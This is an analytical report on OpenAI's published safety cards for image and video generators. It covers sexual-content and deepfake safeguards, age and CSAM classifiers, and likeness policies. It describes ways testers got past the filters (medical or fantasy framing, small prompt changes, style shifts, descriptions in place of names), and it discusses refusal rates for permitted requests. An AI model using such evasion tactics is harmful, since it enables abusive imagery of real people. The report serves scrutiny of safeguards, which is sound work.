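For Sora, OpenAI combined rewritten prompts, blocklists and output classifiers, and set stricter thresholds for uploaded images than for text. Outside testers found that medical, science-fiction and fantasy settings weakened the safeguards against erotic content until OpenAI added further safeguards. In the early trial of DALL·E 3, some users had also got pictures with nudity in a medical context. Medical nudity is hard for any filter to handle because a lot of it is legitimate.

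OpenAI then measured how many violating samples the safeguards stopped. The input checks stopped 97.25%, and the whole system, including checks on the finished video, stopped 97.59%. The difference of 0.34 percentage points can't be a count of extra videos stopped by the output checks, because OpenAI used about 200 samples per category, and 0.34% of 200 is only 0.68 of a video.

The percentages must therefore come from a somewhat larger set. The smallest set that produces both has 291 samples, of which eight got past the input checks and seven got past the whole system. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and "about 200" would be a loose description of 291. If it is right, the output checks stopped one of the eight samples that reached them.

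Eight samples are too few to judge the final safeguard, though catching only one in eight would be a poor result. Some of the seven videos it let through may also have been harmless, since a bad prompt can produce an innocent video. OpenAI says that after these tests it adjusted its thresholds and applied stricter moderation to uploads showing people, so the released version may have done better.

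### 4o image generation and Sora 2

The addendum for 4o image generation gives results for erotic content on 364 prompts from human testers and 927 from automated red teaming.

| Test prompts | Safeguards | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, 364 examples | Filters only | 0.971 | 0.912 |
| Human, 364 examples | Filters and chat refusals | 0.979 | 0.884 |
| Automated, 927 examples | Filters only | 0.990 | 0.875 |
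| Automated, 927 examples | Filters and chat refusals | 0.992 | 0.859 |

The chat model's refusals lowered not_overrefuse much less for sexual content than for violent and hateful imagery, where they lowered it by 12 points. On the human prompts, the drop was less than three points. If OpenAI calculated each score over all 364 examples, the chat model prevented about three unsafe results and needlessly refused about ten prompts. On the automated prompts, it prevented about two unsafe results and needlessly refused about 15 prompts.

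Even so, the full system refused between 12% and 14% of permitted requests in these sets. OpenAI doesn't describe those requests, but they presumably include subjects such as swimwear, life drawing and breastfeeding, which resemble erotic content without being erotic. For a nurse making a leaflet on breastfeeding, this refusal rate matters more than the other scores.

OpenAI said its safeguards against sexual deepfakes were stronger than those against erotica in general, but it didn't report separate scores for 4o, as it later did for Sora 2. For Sora 2, it generated clips from hostile prompts using a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which lacks the usual training to refuse. It graded the clips and then tested whether the safeguards would block the bad ones and let the rest through. This is a better design than the original Sora's because a harmless clip from a bad prompt no longer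 distorts the result.

| Adult nudity and sexual content in Sora 2 | not_unsafe | not_overrefuse |
|---|---|---|
| Without a real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% |
| With a real person's likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% |

The safeguards missed 1.6% of the sexual clips that used someone's likeness and 4.0% of the others. Missing a clip with a likeness is worse, since a sexual deepfake has a victim. The safeguards also blocked fewer permitted clips when a likeness was involved, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have achieved the lower miss rate by blocking everything with a real face. The safeguards probably did better on likenesses because these cases are easier to judge. A nude clip of a recognisable person clearly breaks the rules, whereas a clip of an invented person may be only suggestive, and someone has to decide how suggestive a clip can be.

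OpenAI used thousands of prompts in total but doesn't give the number for each category. The scores for not_unsafe would fit sets as small as 101 clips without a likeness, with four misses, and 125 clips with one, with two misses. The real sets may be much larger. Without their sizes, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the safeguards work better for deepfakes or the difference is due to chance.

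### One picture against four

For Images 2.0, OpenAI named more convincing sexual deepfakes as a new risk but published only overall results. OpenAI first broke down that model's results five months later, when it used the model as the baseline for Images 2.5. The counts in brackets below are an inference from the nine percentages, which all fit a set of 193 prompts. The counts in each row add up to 193.

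| Model | Safe picture generated | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% (20) | 89.1% (172) | 0.52% (1) |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% (28) | 84.5% (163) | 1.04% (2) |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% (20) | 87.6% (169) | 2.07% (4) |

Sunburst showed one unsafe sexual picture and its predecessor, Images 2.0, showed four, a reduction of three quarters. The difference is not statistically significant under the McNemar test, which looks only at prompts where the two models differ. If Sunburst failed on one of the same prompts as Images 2.0, the models differed on three prompts, all in Sunburst's favour, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance 25% of the time. If Sunburst failed on a different prompt, the split was four to one in its favour, and one at least that uneven happens by chance 37.5% of the time.

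Across all subjects, Sunburst produced a harmless picture for 77% of hostile prompts. For sexual prompts it did so only 10% of the time, and the safeguards blocked another 89%. OpenAI's main measurable improvement in Images 2.5, turning bad requests into harmless pictures, therefore hardly shows up in this category. OpenAI doesn't say why. The sexual prompts may have been more blatant than the others, or its policy checks may block them more readily. As with the overall figures, some of the blocks may have been needless.

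The sexual row may also leave out some deepfakes, because OpenAI doesn't say where it counts a fake nude of a real person. Its separate "other" category includes "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people", along with religious satire and jailbreaks. Sunburst's unsafe rate in that category was 1.64%, three times its rate in the sexual row.

### The rules on erotica and sexual deepfakes

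OpenAI has banned erotica and non-consensual intimate imagery (sexual or nude pictures of real people who haven't agreed to them) throughout this period, but for different reasons, and only the ban on erotica has come close to changing. Sora was open only to adults, but OpenAI still prohibited all explicit sexual content. For 4o image generation, it aimed to prevent all erotic imagery and added heightened safeguards against "any type of sexual deepfakes". Its list of prohibited uses for Sora 2 names non-consensual intimate imagery but not erotica in general, though in testing the safeguards still blocked adult sexual content with no real person in it.

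In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from that December. The feature, which became known as "adult mode", missed that date, and OpenAI postponed it again in early spring 2026 after a meeting with a council of experts, according to *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), an article on the Ukrainian technology site InternetUA. By September it had no launch date and the existing limits on erotic content still applied, according to *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), a column in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica. Both articles describe the plan in terms of conversations, so it may never have extended to images.

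The case for an adult mode is that adults can decide for themselves what to read and look at, and that a ban on erotica about invented people protects nobody in particular. One practical objection is that OpenAI has to know who is an adult, and A Crítica describes reliable age checks as a condition of the plan. Pictures are harder than text because once a generator is allowed to draw nudity, preventing sexual deepfakes depends only on detecting whether a face belongs to a real person. A ban on all nudity is cruder, but it doesn't require a classifier to recognise private individuals who weren't in its training data.

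InternetUA reports that OpenAI's guidelines ban erotic content and extreme violence except in some educational, historical, artistic or news contexts. It mentions no such exception to the ban on non-consensual intimate material.

### Tests by outsiders

In June 2026 Mindgard, a British company that looks for ways around AI safeguards, told the BBC that it had got ChatGPT to produce sexualised and violent images. The researchers needed only small changes to their prompts. The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) identifies the version as GPT-5.4. Images 2.0 had been available in ChatGPT since April, so it probably generated the pictures.

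Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, was worried because the instruction looked innocent and the model added the violent and sexualised content itself. InternetUA reports that some of the pictures contained hints of sexual crimes. OpenAI had found a milder form of this problem with DALL·E 3 and the picnic. A check on the prompt can detect little in such cases, so the check on the finished picture has to catch almost everything. In OpenAI's own test of Images 2.0 in instant mode, that check missed about 13% of forbidden pictures.

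OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against this type of prompt, and the researchers say they then found other ways around them. Mindgard sells this kind of testing and so benefits from alarming results, but the new safeguards suggest the weakness was real. The test doesn't show how often the method worked. A system can score 99% for safe output and still be reliably tricked, because a fixed set of 3,112 prompts won't contain a trick that nobody at OpenAI has thought of.

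In the autumn, the Guardian asked several chatbots to remove the hijab from an AI-generated picture of a woman. A far-right French member of parliament had previously posted a photograph of a Muslim woman, altered so that her hair and arms were bare instead of covered by a hijab and a long dress. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok removed the hijab in the Guardian's test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini Removed a Hijab in Guardian Tests* (2026). Google's Gemini first declined, then produced a picture without the hijab when asked to make the woman look more "western". OpenAI declined to comment.

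Tech Times UK's *AI Chatbots Strip Muslim Women's Hijabs When Asked* (2026) reports that the chatbots refused some requests to remove dresses, as one would expect from safeguards built to detect nudity. A classifier like the one for DALL·E 3 would rightly give a picture of a woman with uncovered hair a low score, because she isn't nude. But a woman who covers her hair in public may feel that an edit uncovering it exposes her body, which is the same harm that rules against fake nudes exist to prevent. A better nudity classifier wouldn't help her, because the system would need to compare the original with the edit and check whether the edit uncovered something the person had chosen to cover.

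## What do the cards report about children and teenagers?

The DALL·E 3 card has no section on child safety. OpenAI added one 14 months later, in the Sora card, to explain how it tries to keep child sexual abuse material (CSAM) out of its generators. When it released Sora 2, it still referred readers to that section for the details. OpenAI had probably been running a child-safety classifier on DALL·E images without describing it, because one of the checks on Sora's finished videos was an existing DALL·E image classifier that looks for child-safety violations.

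### Detecting and reporting abuse images

When someone uploads a picture or video to Sora, OpenAI first compares it with known CSAM using Safer, a tool from the American non-profit Thorn. Safer reduces each file to a short digital fingerprint, or hash, and looks for it on a list of confirmed abuse images. *Build with child safety in mind*, OpenAI's guide for outside developers, explains that this kind of fingerprint still matches after someone resizes or compresses the file.

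Hash matching recognises only images that someone has already catalogued, so it can't detect newly generated CSAM. OpenAI therefore also uses a Thorn classifier that looks for CSAM it hasn't seen before. OpenAI described using this classifier on uploads to Sora, and with 4o image generation it used the classifier on the generated pictures as well.

A separate moderation classifier looks for sexual content involving minors in text, images and video. OpenAI describes it as the model behind its public Moderation API, but in that API this category covers only text. OpenAI also warns in its developer guide that the API is no substitute for dedicated CSAM detection. Sora's classifiers check finished videos at two frames per second, or 40 frames in the longest clip, and block the whole video if they find a problem in any frame.

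If an upload matches known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), OpenAI rejects it and reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. NCMEC reviews the reports and sends them to the police. The 4o addendum adds that OpenAI also bans the account.

OpenAI's experts also review content, but only after a classifier has flagged it, according to *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025). They can therefore correct a false alarm, such as a parent's photograph of a baby in the bath, but can't find what the classifiers missed.

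In both Sora cards, OpenAI says that API and business customers can have the scanning removed if they meet strict criteria, which it doesn't list. The 4o addendum mentions no such exception.

### Sora's under-18 classifier

OpenAI built a classifier for Sora that predicts whether a picture shows someone under 18 or whether the accompanying text refers to a minor. OpenAI refused to animate uploaded pictures that showed a child. Sora could still make a video from a written request that mentioned a child, but with much stricter limits on sexual content, violence and self-harm.

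These rules covered realistic images of children. OpenAI allowed cartoons, sketches and other obviously invented pictures of children as long as they weren't sexual, so the classifier was supposed to label a cartoon child "not child". OpenAI tested the classifier on 4,974 images.

| Type of picture | Images | Labelled "child" | Labelled "not child" | Correct, from the counts | Accuracy as printed |
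|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic child | 1,589 | 1,555 | 34 | 97.86% | 97.86% |
| Realistic adult | 1,370 | 36 | 1,334 | 97.37% | 99.28% |
| Fictitious adult | 965 | 7 | 958 | 99.27% | 97.37% |
| Fictitious child | 1,050 | 323 | 727 | 69.24% | 69.24% |

OpenAI seems to have swapped the classifier's two accuracy figures for adults. The counts work out to 97.37% for realistic adults and 99.27% for fictitious ones, but the card lists 99.28% for realistic adults and 97.37% for fictitious ones (the 0.01-point difference is probably a rounding error). Based on the counts, the classifier mistook one realistic adult in 38 for a child, while the printed figure implies about one in 140.

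The 69.24% for fictitious children means that the classifier treated 323 of 1,050 drawn or animated children as real. These mistakes affect people such as illustrators of children's books, and they account for most of the classifier's false alarms. It labelled 1,921 pictures "child", of which 1,555 showed realistic children, so its precision was 80.95%. Without the fictitious children, precision would have been 97.3%. OpenAI called its approach cautious and said it would keep looking for the right balance.

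The classifier's failure to identify 34 realistic children matters more, but those uploads still had to pass the checks for CSAM and sexual content.

OpenAI also warned that racial bias may lead age-estimation models to systematically underestimate the ages of people from certain groups. Sora would then refuse photographs of adults from those groups more often. OpenAI promised to study this in the following months, but it reported no results by race for Sora's classifier or for the version it built for 4o image generation three months later.

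### Photographs of children in 4o image generation

For 4o, OpenAI adapted Sora's classifier to give each uploaded picture one of three labels: no photorealistic person, photorealistic adult or photorealistic child. A family photograph with both adults and children should be labeled "child". OpenAI tested this classifier on nearly 4,000 images.

| Label | Images | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
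| Photorealistic person of any age | 2,033 | 0.905 | 0.99 |
| Photorealistic adult | 919 | 0.80 | 0.776 |
| Photorealistic child | 1,113 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

OpenAI tuned the classifier to choose "child" in doubtful cases and says that it may take younger-looking adults for children. In the table, the classifier mislabelled 22.4% of the adults, about 206 people. It overlooked only about 1% of all the people in the test, some 20 pictures, so it must have labelled most of those 206 adults as children, or about one in five of all the adults tested.

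The classifier's precision for children is about 80% for both Sora and 4o. Sora's false positives were mostly drawings of children mistaken for photographs, while 4o's were mostly adults mistaken for children. The 4o version also caught a slightly smaller share of the real children (97%, against almost 98% for Sora). OpenAI may have tested the 4o version on younger-looking adults, so this doesn't prove that the classifier got worse.

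Precision would be much lower still if few uploads showed children. In the test, 1,113 of nearly 4,000 images (about 28%) showed children, and the classifier caught about 1,080 of them. Its precision was 80%, so it must also have flagged about 270 of the roughly 2,900 other images, a false-alarm rate of about 9.4%.

Suppose people upload 10,000 pictures and only 5% (500) show children. The classifier correctly flags 485 of these, but it also flags 9.4% of the other 9,500, or about 890. Only 485 of its 1,375 flags are then correct, so precision falls from 80% to 35%. Nearly two thirds of the people whose edits it blocks would not have uploaded a photograph of a child. OpenAI's choice to err towards "child" is reasonable, because these people lose an edit, whereas a missed photograph could lead to a harmful edit of a real child.

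The classifier enforced OpenAI's ban, at launch, on editing photographs of children. OpenAI said it would consider later whether it could allow such edits safely. Users could still generate photorealistic children from a written description, subject to the other rules, though OpenAI tried to block realistic pictures of famous minors.

OpenAI doesn't explain why it treated the two cases differently. The likely reason is that an edited photograph can humiliate a real child, while a picture of an invented child eating breakfast harms nobody and is useful to a school or an advertiser. But if the generator may draw realistic children, OpenAI has to rely on its other filters to recognise every sexual picture of a child. A complete ban would be easier to enforce, but it would also rule out many ordinary pictures.

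### Teenagers as users

The original Sora was only for adults, but OpenAI's image generators in ChatGPT, and later Sora 2, were open to teenagers from the age of 13. For 4o image generation, OpenAI applied stricter limits to users it believed to be under 18, with extra protections against self-harm and extremist content.

Sora 2 was a social app as well as a generator, and its safeguards for teenagers went further. OpenAI gave teenagers stricter privacy settings by default, limited how others could use their likeness, and made it harder for unknown adults to find or contact them. If an uploaded picture or video seemed to show a minor, OpenAI applied tighter limits to everything the user made from it, including with the "cameo" feature, which let people put themselves into videos. OpenAI also introduced parental controls, but gave the details in a separate post rather than in the card.

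Most of these protections depend on knowing which users are under 18. OpenAI wrote that it was investing in age prediction, but it didn't report how often its predictions were correct. It also used classifiers to try to keep the public feed suitable for teenagers. This protection was more robust because it didn't depend on the viewer's age.

Outside testers examined youth safety in Sora 2, but none of the six rows in the card's results table covers children or teenage accounts. The cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5 mention several evaluation stacks for minors but report no results from them. The two age classifiers are therefore the only child-safety measures with published scores in the cards from DALL·E 3 to Images 2.5.

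### Why the law limits testing

Possessing or creating CSAM is a crime in the United States. OpenAI says this makes it illegal to use it in red teaming, "even simulated". With Images 2.0, OpenAI tested its other rules by letting the model draw forbidden pictures. It can't test for CSAM this way because a successful attack would produce an illegal image.

OpenAI published results for age classifiers and not for CSAM detection, probably because age classifiers are much easier to test, since ordinary photographs of children are enough. But recognising a child is a different task from recognising abuse, and the age classifier scores don't measure how often a generator would produce an abuse image for a determined user.

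OpenAI has supported a bill in New York, the Child Sexual Abuse Material Prevention Act, that would legally protect companies' responsible work to detect and report this material. Any such law is difficult to draft because it must protect genuine testing without giving offenders an excuse.

### The case for publishing how well detection works

In April 2026, François, Mitchell and colleagues argued in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* that every child-safety classifier should have a published model card.

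Their argument starts from the two ways of detecting new abuse images, which are to train a classifier on confirmed CSAM or to combine a nudity detector with an age estimator. The second avoids training on illegal material but can miss abuse if the child's face is out of view or the nudity isn't explicit. A safety team usually can't find out which method a supplier uses, let alone how well it works on AI-generated images or on children with different skin tones. The team may then set its thresholds badly, assign too few human reviewers or abandon the tool.

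François and colleagues attribute the secrecy partly to limited competition, because there are fewer than five commercial classifiers for new CSAM and suppliers therefore have little competitive reason to publish their classifiers' weaknesses.

One objection to publishing weaknesses is that it would help offenders avoid detection. François and colleagues reply that offenders find weaknesses anyway, and that a good system has several layers, so no single failure is enough to defeat it. Their reply is convincing for broad statistics, because an offender who knows that a classifier misses 15% of images still doesn't know which ones. It would be less convincing for detailed descriptions of the images that get through.

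The other objection is that no standard test exists, so the first company to publish would look bad beside competitors that publish nothing. François and colleagues want companies to publish imperfect results anyway. They also propose that a trusted body such as NCMEC keep a secure set of verified images. Developers would submit their classifiers and receive scores for each type of image and group of children, without access to the images.

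### OpenAI's CSAM classifier

OpenAI published its CSAM Image Classifier Model Card seven months later. The classifier looks for CSAM that isn't on any list of known images, and separately signals whether an image may be AI-generated. NCMEC helped OpenAI train and test it on material from past cases, under controlled access. OpenAI offers it free to organisations that can review flagged images and report them to NCMEC.

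Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) summarises the results on images that users had uploaded. OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool but find about as many abusive ones, so its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 and still find about 100, raising precision from 10% to 19%.

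The benefit is therefore fewer false alarms, not more abuse found. Fewer false alarms let reviewers spend their time on real cases and look through fewer innocent people's pictures.

Three companies tried the classifier before its release, and each reported a different measure. At fal, reviewers confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new CSAM. At invideo AI, one flagged case in four led to a ban. SafetyKit found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. The 72% is a form of precision and the 90% a form of recall, so they don't show whether the classifier worked better for SafetyKit than for fal.

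The most worrying result, reported by Rodriguez and colleagues, is that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged "Black", compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the test images resemble real ones, this classifier is two and a half to four times as likely to miss abuse of Black children as abuse of children in the other groups.

The error OpenAI had warned about with Sora was underestimating an adult's age, which leads to a needless refusal. Here, the classifier fails to detect abuse of a child. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show improvement. They also note that nobody can tell whether competing classifiers do better, since their makers publish no comparable cards. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a result this bad, which gives safety teams a reason to add other checks instead of relying on this classifier alone.

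The classifier also does worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI hasn't tested it on video, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST, which makes free safety software, calls the card a milestone, but it isn't neutral. It worked with OpenAI to build the classifier into its own review tool, and its founding president, Camille François, co-wrote both articles in favour of such cards. The card itself also calls for shared, independent tests of CSAM detection, which would remove the need to rely on either organisation's judgement.

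### Reports to NCMEC

Every six months, OpenAI publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC. The latest figures come from OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page, and the earlier ones from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*, which summarizes an Ars Technica article.

| Period | Reports to NCMEC | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|
| January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
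| January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |

The number of reports rose by 69% in the latest year. The year before, it rose 79-fold, while the number of pieces of content rose 23-fold. Part of that earlier increase in reports came from OpenAI including fewer pieces in each one. It averaged more than three pieces per report in 2024 and about one in 2025.

The figures count reports, not offenders or victims. OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image, and it includes follow-up reports in the total. The figures also cover uploads as well as requests, so they don't isolate the image generators. For example, OpenAI has found users uploading abuse images to ChatGPT and asking for written descriptions of them. A report about such an upload doesn't show whether Sora or Images 2.0 would generate CSAM.

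Better detection also increases the total, even if the amount of abuse stays the same. ROOST expects this to happen across the industry as more organisations get access to free tools.

OpenAI's new warnings in ChatGPT may reduce the number of cases it reports if they persuade some people to stop looking for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). When someone tries to find it, ChatGPT now interrupts, explains the consequences and points the person to help. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI also removes the conversation and suspends access for 24 hours, and that repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, account closure or a report to the authorities. In 2025 OpenAI said that it bans and reports anyone who tries to generate or upload CSAM, so the milder first step presumably applies to people who only search for it.

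## How have the rules on public figures, likeness and misleading pictures changed?

OpenAI has banned sexual deepfakes throughout the period these cards cover, but its rules on other pictures of real people have changed with almost every new generator.

| Generator | Public figures | Uploaded pictures of people |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 (October 2023) | OpenAI tried to block all of them | None, because the generator took only text |
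| Sora (December 2024) | OpenAI tried to block well-known figures | Open to a selected group of users |
| 4o image generation (March 2025) | Adults allowed unless they opted out | Adults allowed, realistic children not |
| Sora 2 (September 2025) | Living people only with their consent, dead people allowed | Restricted, but users could add themselves through cameos |
| Images 2.0 and 2.5 (2026) | Convincing deepfakes banned | Allowed, with checks on the upload |

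### DALL·E 3 and the block on public figures

The early version of DALL·E 3 could reliably draw public figures on request, and sometimes drew one when the user asked only for "a famous pop-star". OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from an early-user trial and found about 3,500 pictures of public figures, which it says was less than 2.6% of the total. (That implies about 135,000 pictures, so some requests probably produced several.) Before the launch, OpenAI added ChatGPT refusals, a longer blocklist and the output classifier for public figures.

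Removing names from requests didn't always hide who was meant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a request for Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a Hawaiian beach became a request for "a political leader" doing the same. In another, Nelson Mandela became a well-respected elderly black politician, a description that still fits him.

OpenAI then ran two tests of 500 prompts each. For one, GPT-4 wrote prompts that explicitly asked for public figures. A classifier picked out the pictures with faces, GPT-4 tried to identify the faces, and human reviewers checked the labels. Public figures appeared in 2.5% of the early version's pictures and in none of the launch version's.

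The 2.5% is oddly low for a model that could reliably draw public figures. OpenAI ran the test with safeguards on, so ChatGPT had probably already removed many of the names. GPT-4 may also have failed to recognise some less famous faces.

Finding none in 500 doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose that a share p of these requests would produce a public figure, and that the requests are independent of each other. The chance of seeing none in 500 is then (1 − p)^500. If p were 1%, that chance would be 0.7%, so a rate that high is very unlikely. If p were 0.1%, the chance would be 61%, and the test could easily have missed the problem. Statisticians usually draw the line where the chance falls to 5%:

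(1 − p)^500 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.6%

So the test rules out rates above about 0.6%, or one request in 167, with 95% confidence. The limit per picture is higher by an unknown amount, because refused requests produce no picture and OpenAI doesn't say how many pictures it checked. With 200 pictures, for example, the limit would be about 1.5%. The improvement over the early version is still real, because at the old rate of 2.5%, the chance of finding no public figures in even 200 pictures would be less than 1%.

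OpenAI took the other 500 prompts from the trial, choosing ones it had already found likely to produce public figures. About 0.7% of them still did. ChatGPT refused 33.8%, the image system refused another 29.0%, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without a public figure. About one in 53 of the pictures produced showed a public figure.

The block therefore worked fairly well, but it refused 62.8% of these requests, which came from real users. OpenAI notes that these users asked for public figures less explicitly than GPT-4's prompts did, so some may not have wanted one at all. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the refusals were needless.

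### Sora's limits on uploaded faces

With Sora, OpenAI kept rewriting names and using blocklists, and also tried to stop the generator from depicting private individuals whom a user had named. It added a "likeness misuse" filter for requests to show someone in a harmful or misleading way. OpenAI reports scores for its filters on nudity, children and elections, but not for this one.

Name filters don't apply to uploaded photographs, so OpenAI held back the ability to upload pictures and videos of people. Artists with early access to Sora told OpenAI they valued the feature. OpenAI decided to open it to a subset of users, monitor its use closely, and expand access based on what it learned.

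A pilot like this can reveal misuse that testers wouldn't think of, at a scale where staff can still look into individual cases. But people who know OpenAI is watching them closely may behave better than the general public would. OpenAI again restricts uploads of realistic people in Sora 2, and the Sora 2 card doesn't report any results from the pilot.

### The reversal of March 2025

Less than four months after launching Sora, OpenAI stopped blocking still pictures of adult public figures. OpenAI explains in the 4o addendum that the new generator could often draw a public figure from a text prompt alone. The company would give public figures the same protection as other people whose photographs users uploaded for editing, and would still try to stop sexual, hateful and certain violent pictures of them. Public figures could also opt out of being depicted.

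OpenAI said it changed the rule because the old block had also prevented useful pictures, including those used for educational, historical, satirical and political speech. A history teacher couldn't use DALL·E 3 to show Churchill at Yalta, and nobody could use it to draw a cartoon of a serving president.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, gave a fuller defence in a blog post. Willison (2025), in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, quotes her describing the change as a move from "blanket refusals in sensitive areas" to preventing real-world harm. She also argued that employees of AI companies shouldn't decide what other people may create. According to the technology site BGR, she wrote that OpenAI preferred an opt-out list for public figures to judging who was "important enough" for protection.

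Her point about importance is a good one, because any block on public figures needs a list, and someone has to decide whether a town councillor or a teenager with 50,000 followers belongs on it. With an opt-out list, the person concerned makes that decision.

A public figure who wants to opt out first has to know that the list exists. A comment from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) described a flood of generated depictions of public figures within weeks of the launch, and said that Australian politicians had either decided against opting out or didn't know they could. Outsiders can't tell which, so a short opt-out list is poor evidence that people are happy to appear.

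OpenAI also admits in the addendum that someone could use the generator to bully a person in ways that only the victim would understand. For example, a picture of a girl holding a particular brand of biscuit might be a cruel joke at her school that a classifier would not detect. OpenAI says people can report abuse through its help centre, but at best this helps after the picture has been shared.

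The addendum has scores for erotic, violent and illicit content but none for public figures. OpenAI measured how well its block on public figures worked in 2023 but published no comparable test of the policy that replaced it, so readers can't tell how often the generator drew someone who had opted out. To respect an opt-out, the system has to recognise that person in requests and pictures, which DALL·E 3's block sometimes failed to do.

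### Consent in Sora 2

Six months later, OpenAI chose nearly the opposite rule for video. At launch, it did not let Sora 2 make videos of public figures from text, and it aimed to block every video of a real person who had not agreed to appear. A user could agree by recording a cameo, which also let them control how their likeness was used. Even when a person had consented, OpenAI ran additional classifiers to detect non-consensual nudity, graphic violence and some kinds of fraud.

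OpenAI doesn't explain why it required consent for video when it had just chosen an opt-out rule for pictures. One plausible reason is that Sora 2 could copy a voice as well as a face. Another is that it was also a social app, where a humiliating video could spread within minutes.

The block had some of the same weaknesses as DALL·E 3's. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025), an investigation for NewsGuard, which tracks false claims in the news, found that Sora 2 refused prompts that named the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. But on 10 October 2025, it produced videos of a man who looked like him when the prompt described his office instead. The same request failed on several accounts five and six days later, and similar descriptions of Donald Trump and Elon Musk didn't work either. OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, or the first result may have been luck.

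### The dead, the actors and their union

Dead people can't record cameos, so OpenAI had to choose between blocking all historical figures and allowing them all, and it allowed them. Users could still make videos of dead celebrities, according to *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review.

Within three weeks, realistic videos of Martin Luther King Jr. had spread across social media. They showed him making crude and racist remarks, stealing from a grocery store and fleeing from the police (Michigan Public, 2025). His daughter, Bernice King, complained that people were using his image in a "demeaning, disjointed" way (Fortune, 2025). Other families objected too. *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025), a post on a University of North Carolina law journal's site, lists Robin Williams and Stephen Hawking among the people users had faked.

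On 16 October 2025, OpenAI and Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate announced that Sora would stop making videos of him while OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for historical figures. Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* quotes OpenAI as saying there are "strong free speech interests in depicting historical figures" but that it believes public figures and their families "should ultimately have control" over their likeness. Representatives of other dead people could now also ask OpenAI to block depictions of them.

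Sora 2 therefore required living people to opt in before their likeness could be used, while estates could opt out on behalf of the dead. This helps a family with lawyers and a press office more than the grandchildren of a minor politician. It also lets heirs block the use of a likeness in a respectful documentary as easily as in an insulting joke. OpenAI's statement is hard to reconcile with Jang's argument in March, because satire and history are the uses that suffer when families make the final decision.

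Actors had a different complaint. OpenAI's policy had required their consent from the beginning, but users still made videos with the face and voice of Bryan Cranston, the star of *Breaking Bad*, who had not opted in. He took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On 20 October 2025 Cranston, the union, OpenAI and several talent agencies issued a joint statement in which OpenAI expressed regret for these "unintentional generations" and announced stronger safeguards on voice and likeness. The parties also supported the NO FAKES Act, a bill in the US Congress against unauthorised digital replicas of people.

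OpenAI had to change its rules after the King videos, which the existing rules allowed. The Cranston videos already broke the rules, so OpenAI had to improve its enforcement. Readers of the Sora 2 card could not have predicted the enforcement problem, because none of the six rows in its results table measures how often the system blocked videos of people who hadn't given consent.

### Who should decide?

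A big advantage of a blanket block is that the person in the picture doesn't have to do anything. A form on OpenAI's website doesn't help a candidate who learns of a fake video on the morning of an election. With a block, OpenAI also doesn't have to distinguish satire from smears, which people disagree about even when they know all the facts. But a block also prevents some satire, history and journalism, and it leads to refusals for people who weren't asking for a picture of a public figure. It also protects only people famous enough to be on the list.

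Allowing pictures of people unless they opt out is easiest to justify for political cartoons. Few people think a cartoonist should need a president's consent, and a consent rule would have prevented the picture of Kim Jong-un with his ukulele. But the opt-out in the 4o addendum has no exception for heads of government, so a ruler who dislikes mockery can use it. It would then protect the people satire is aimed at, while private people who have never heard of the opt-out could still be depicted.

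Opt-in consent treats a film star and a schoolteacher alike, so OpenAI doesn't have to judge who is important. It suits realistic video especially well, because a convincing clip of someone saying something they never said can hurt them before anyone points out that it's false. For most such clips, an actor or an obvious caricature would do nearly as well. Consent works badly for the dead, who can't give it, and for politicians who refuse it.

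Consent looks like the right default for realistic video of living people. There is a much weaker case for letting people veto drawings and caricatures that nobody could mistake for a photograph, and an opt-out already gives politicians more control than a newspaper does. OpenAI's rules since 2025 roughly follow this distinction, but they vary by product rather than by realism, so a photorealistic still from 4o fell under the looser opt-out rule.

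In the cards for Images 2.0 and Images 2.5, OpenAI no longer discusses opting out. It writes that convincing deepfakes of real people, including political ones, violate its usage policies. This sounds closer to a rule about realism and deception, but OpenAI doesn't explain in either card how it distinguishes a satirical picture of a politician from a political deepfake.

### Misleading pictures and Sora's election filter

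None of these rules would stop a fake news report with no famous people in it. In 2023, outside testers found that DALL·E 3 refused many requests for misleading realistic pictures or produced unconvincing ones. By changing the visual style in certain ways, they got around both obstacles and made believable pictures of political events that had never happened. Forged documents were less of a worry, because the model was bad at making them and other software was better. OpenAI added that it had seen no evidence of large-scale use of DALL·E 2 for disinformation in the previous year.

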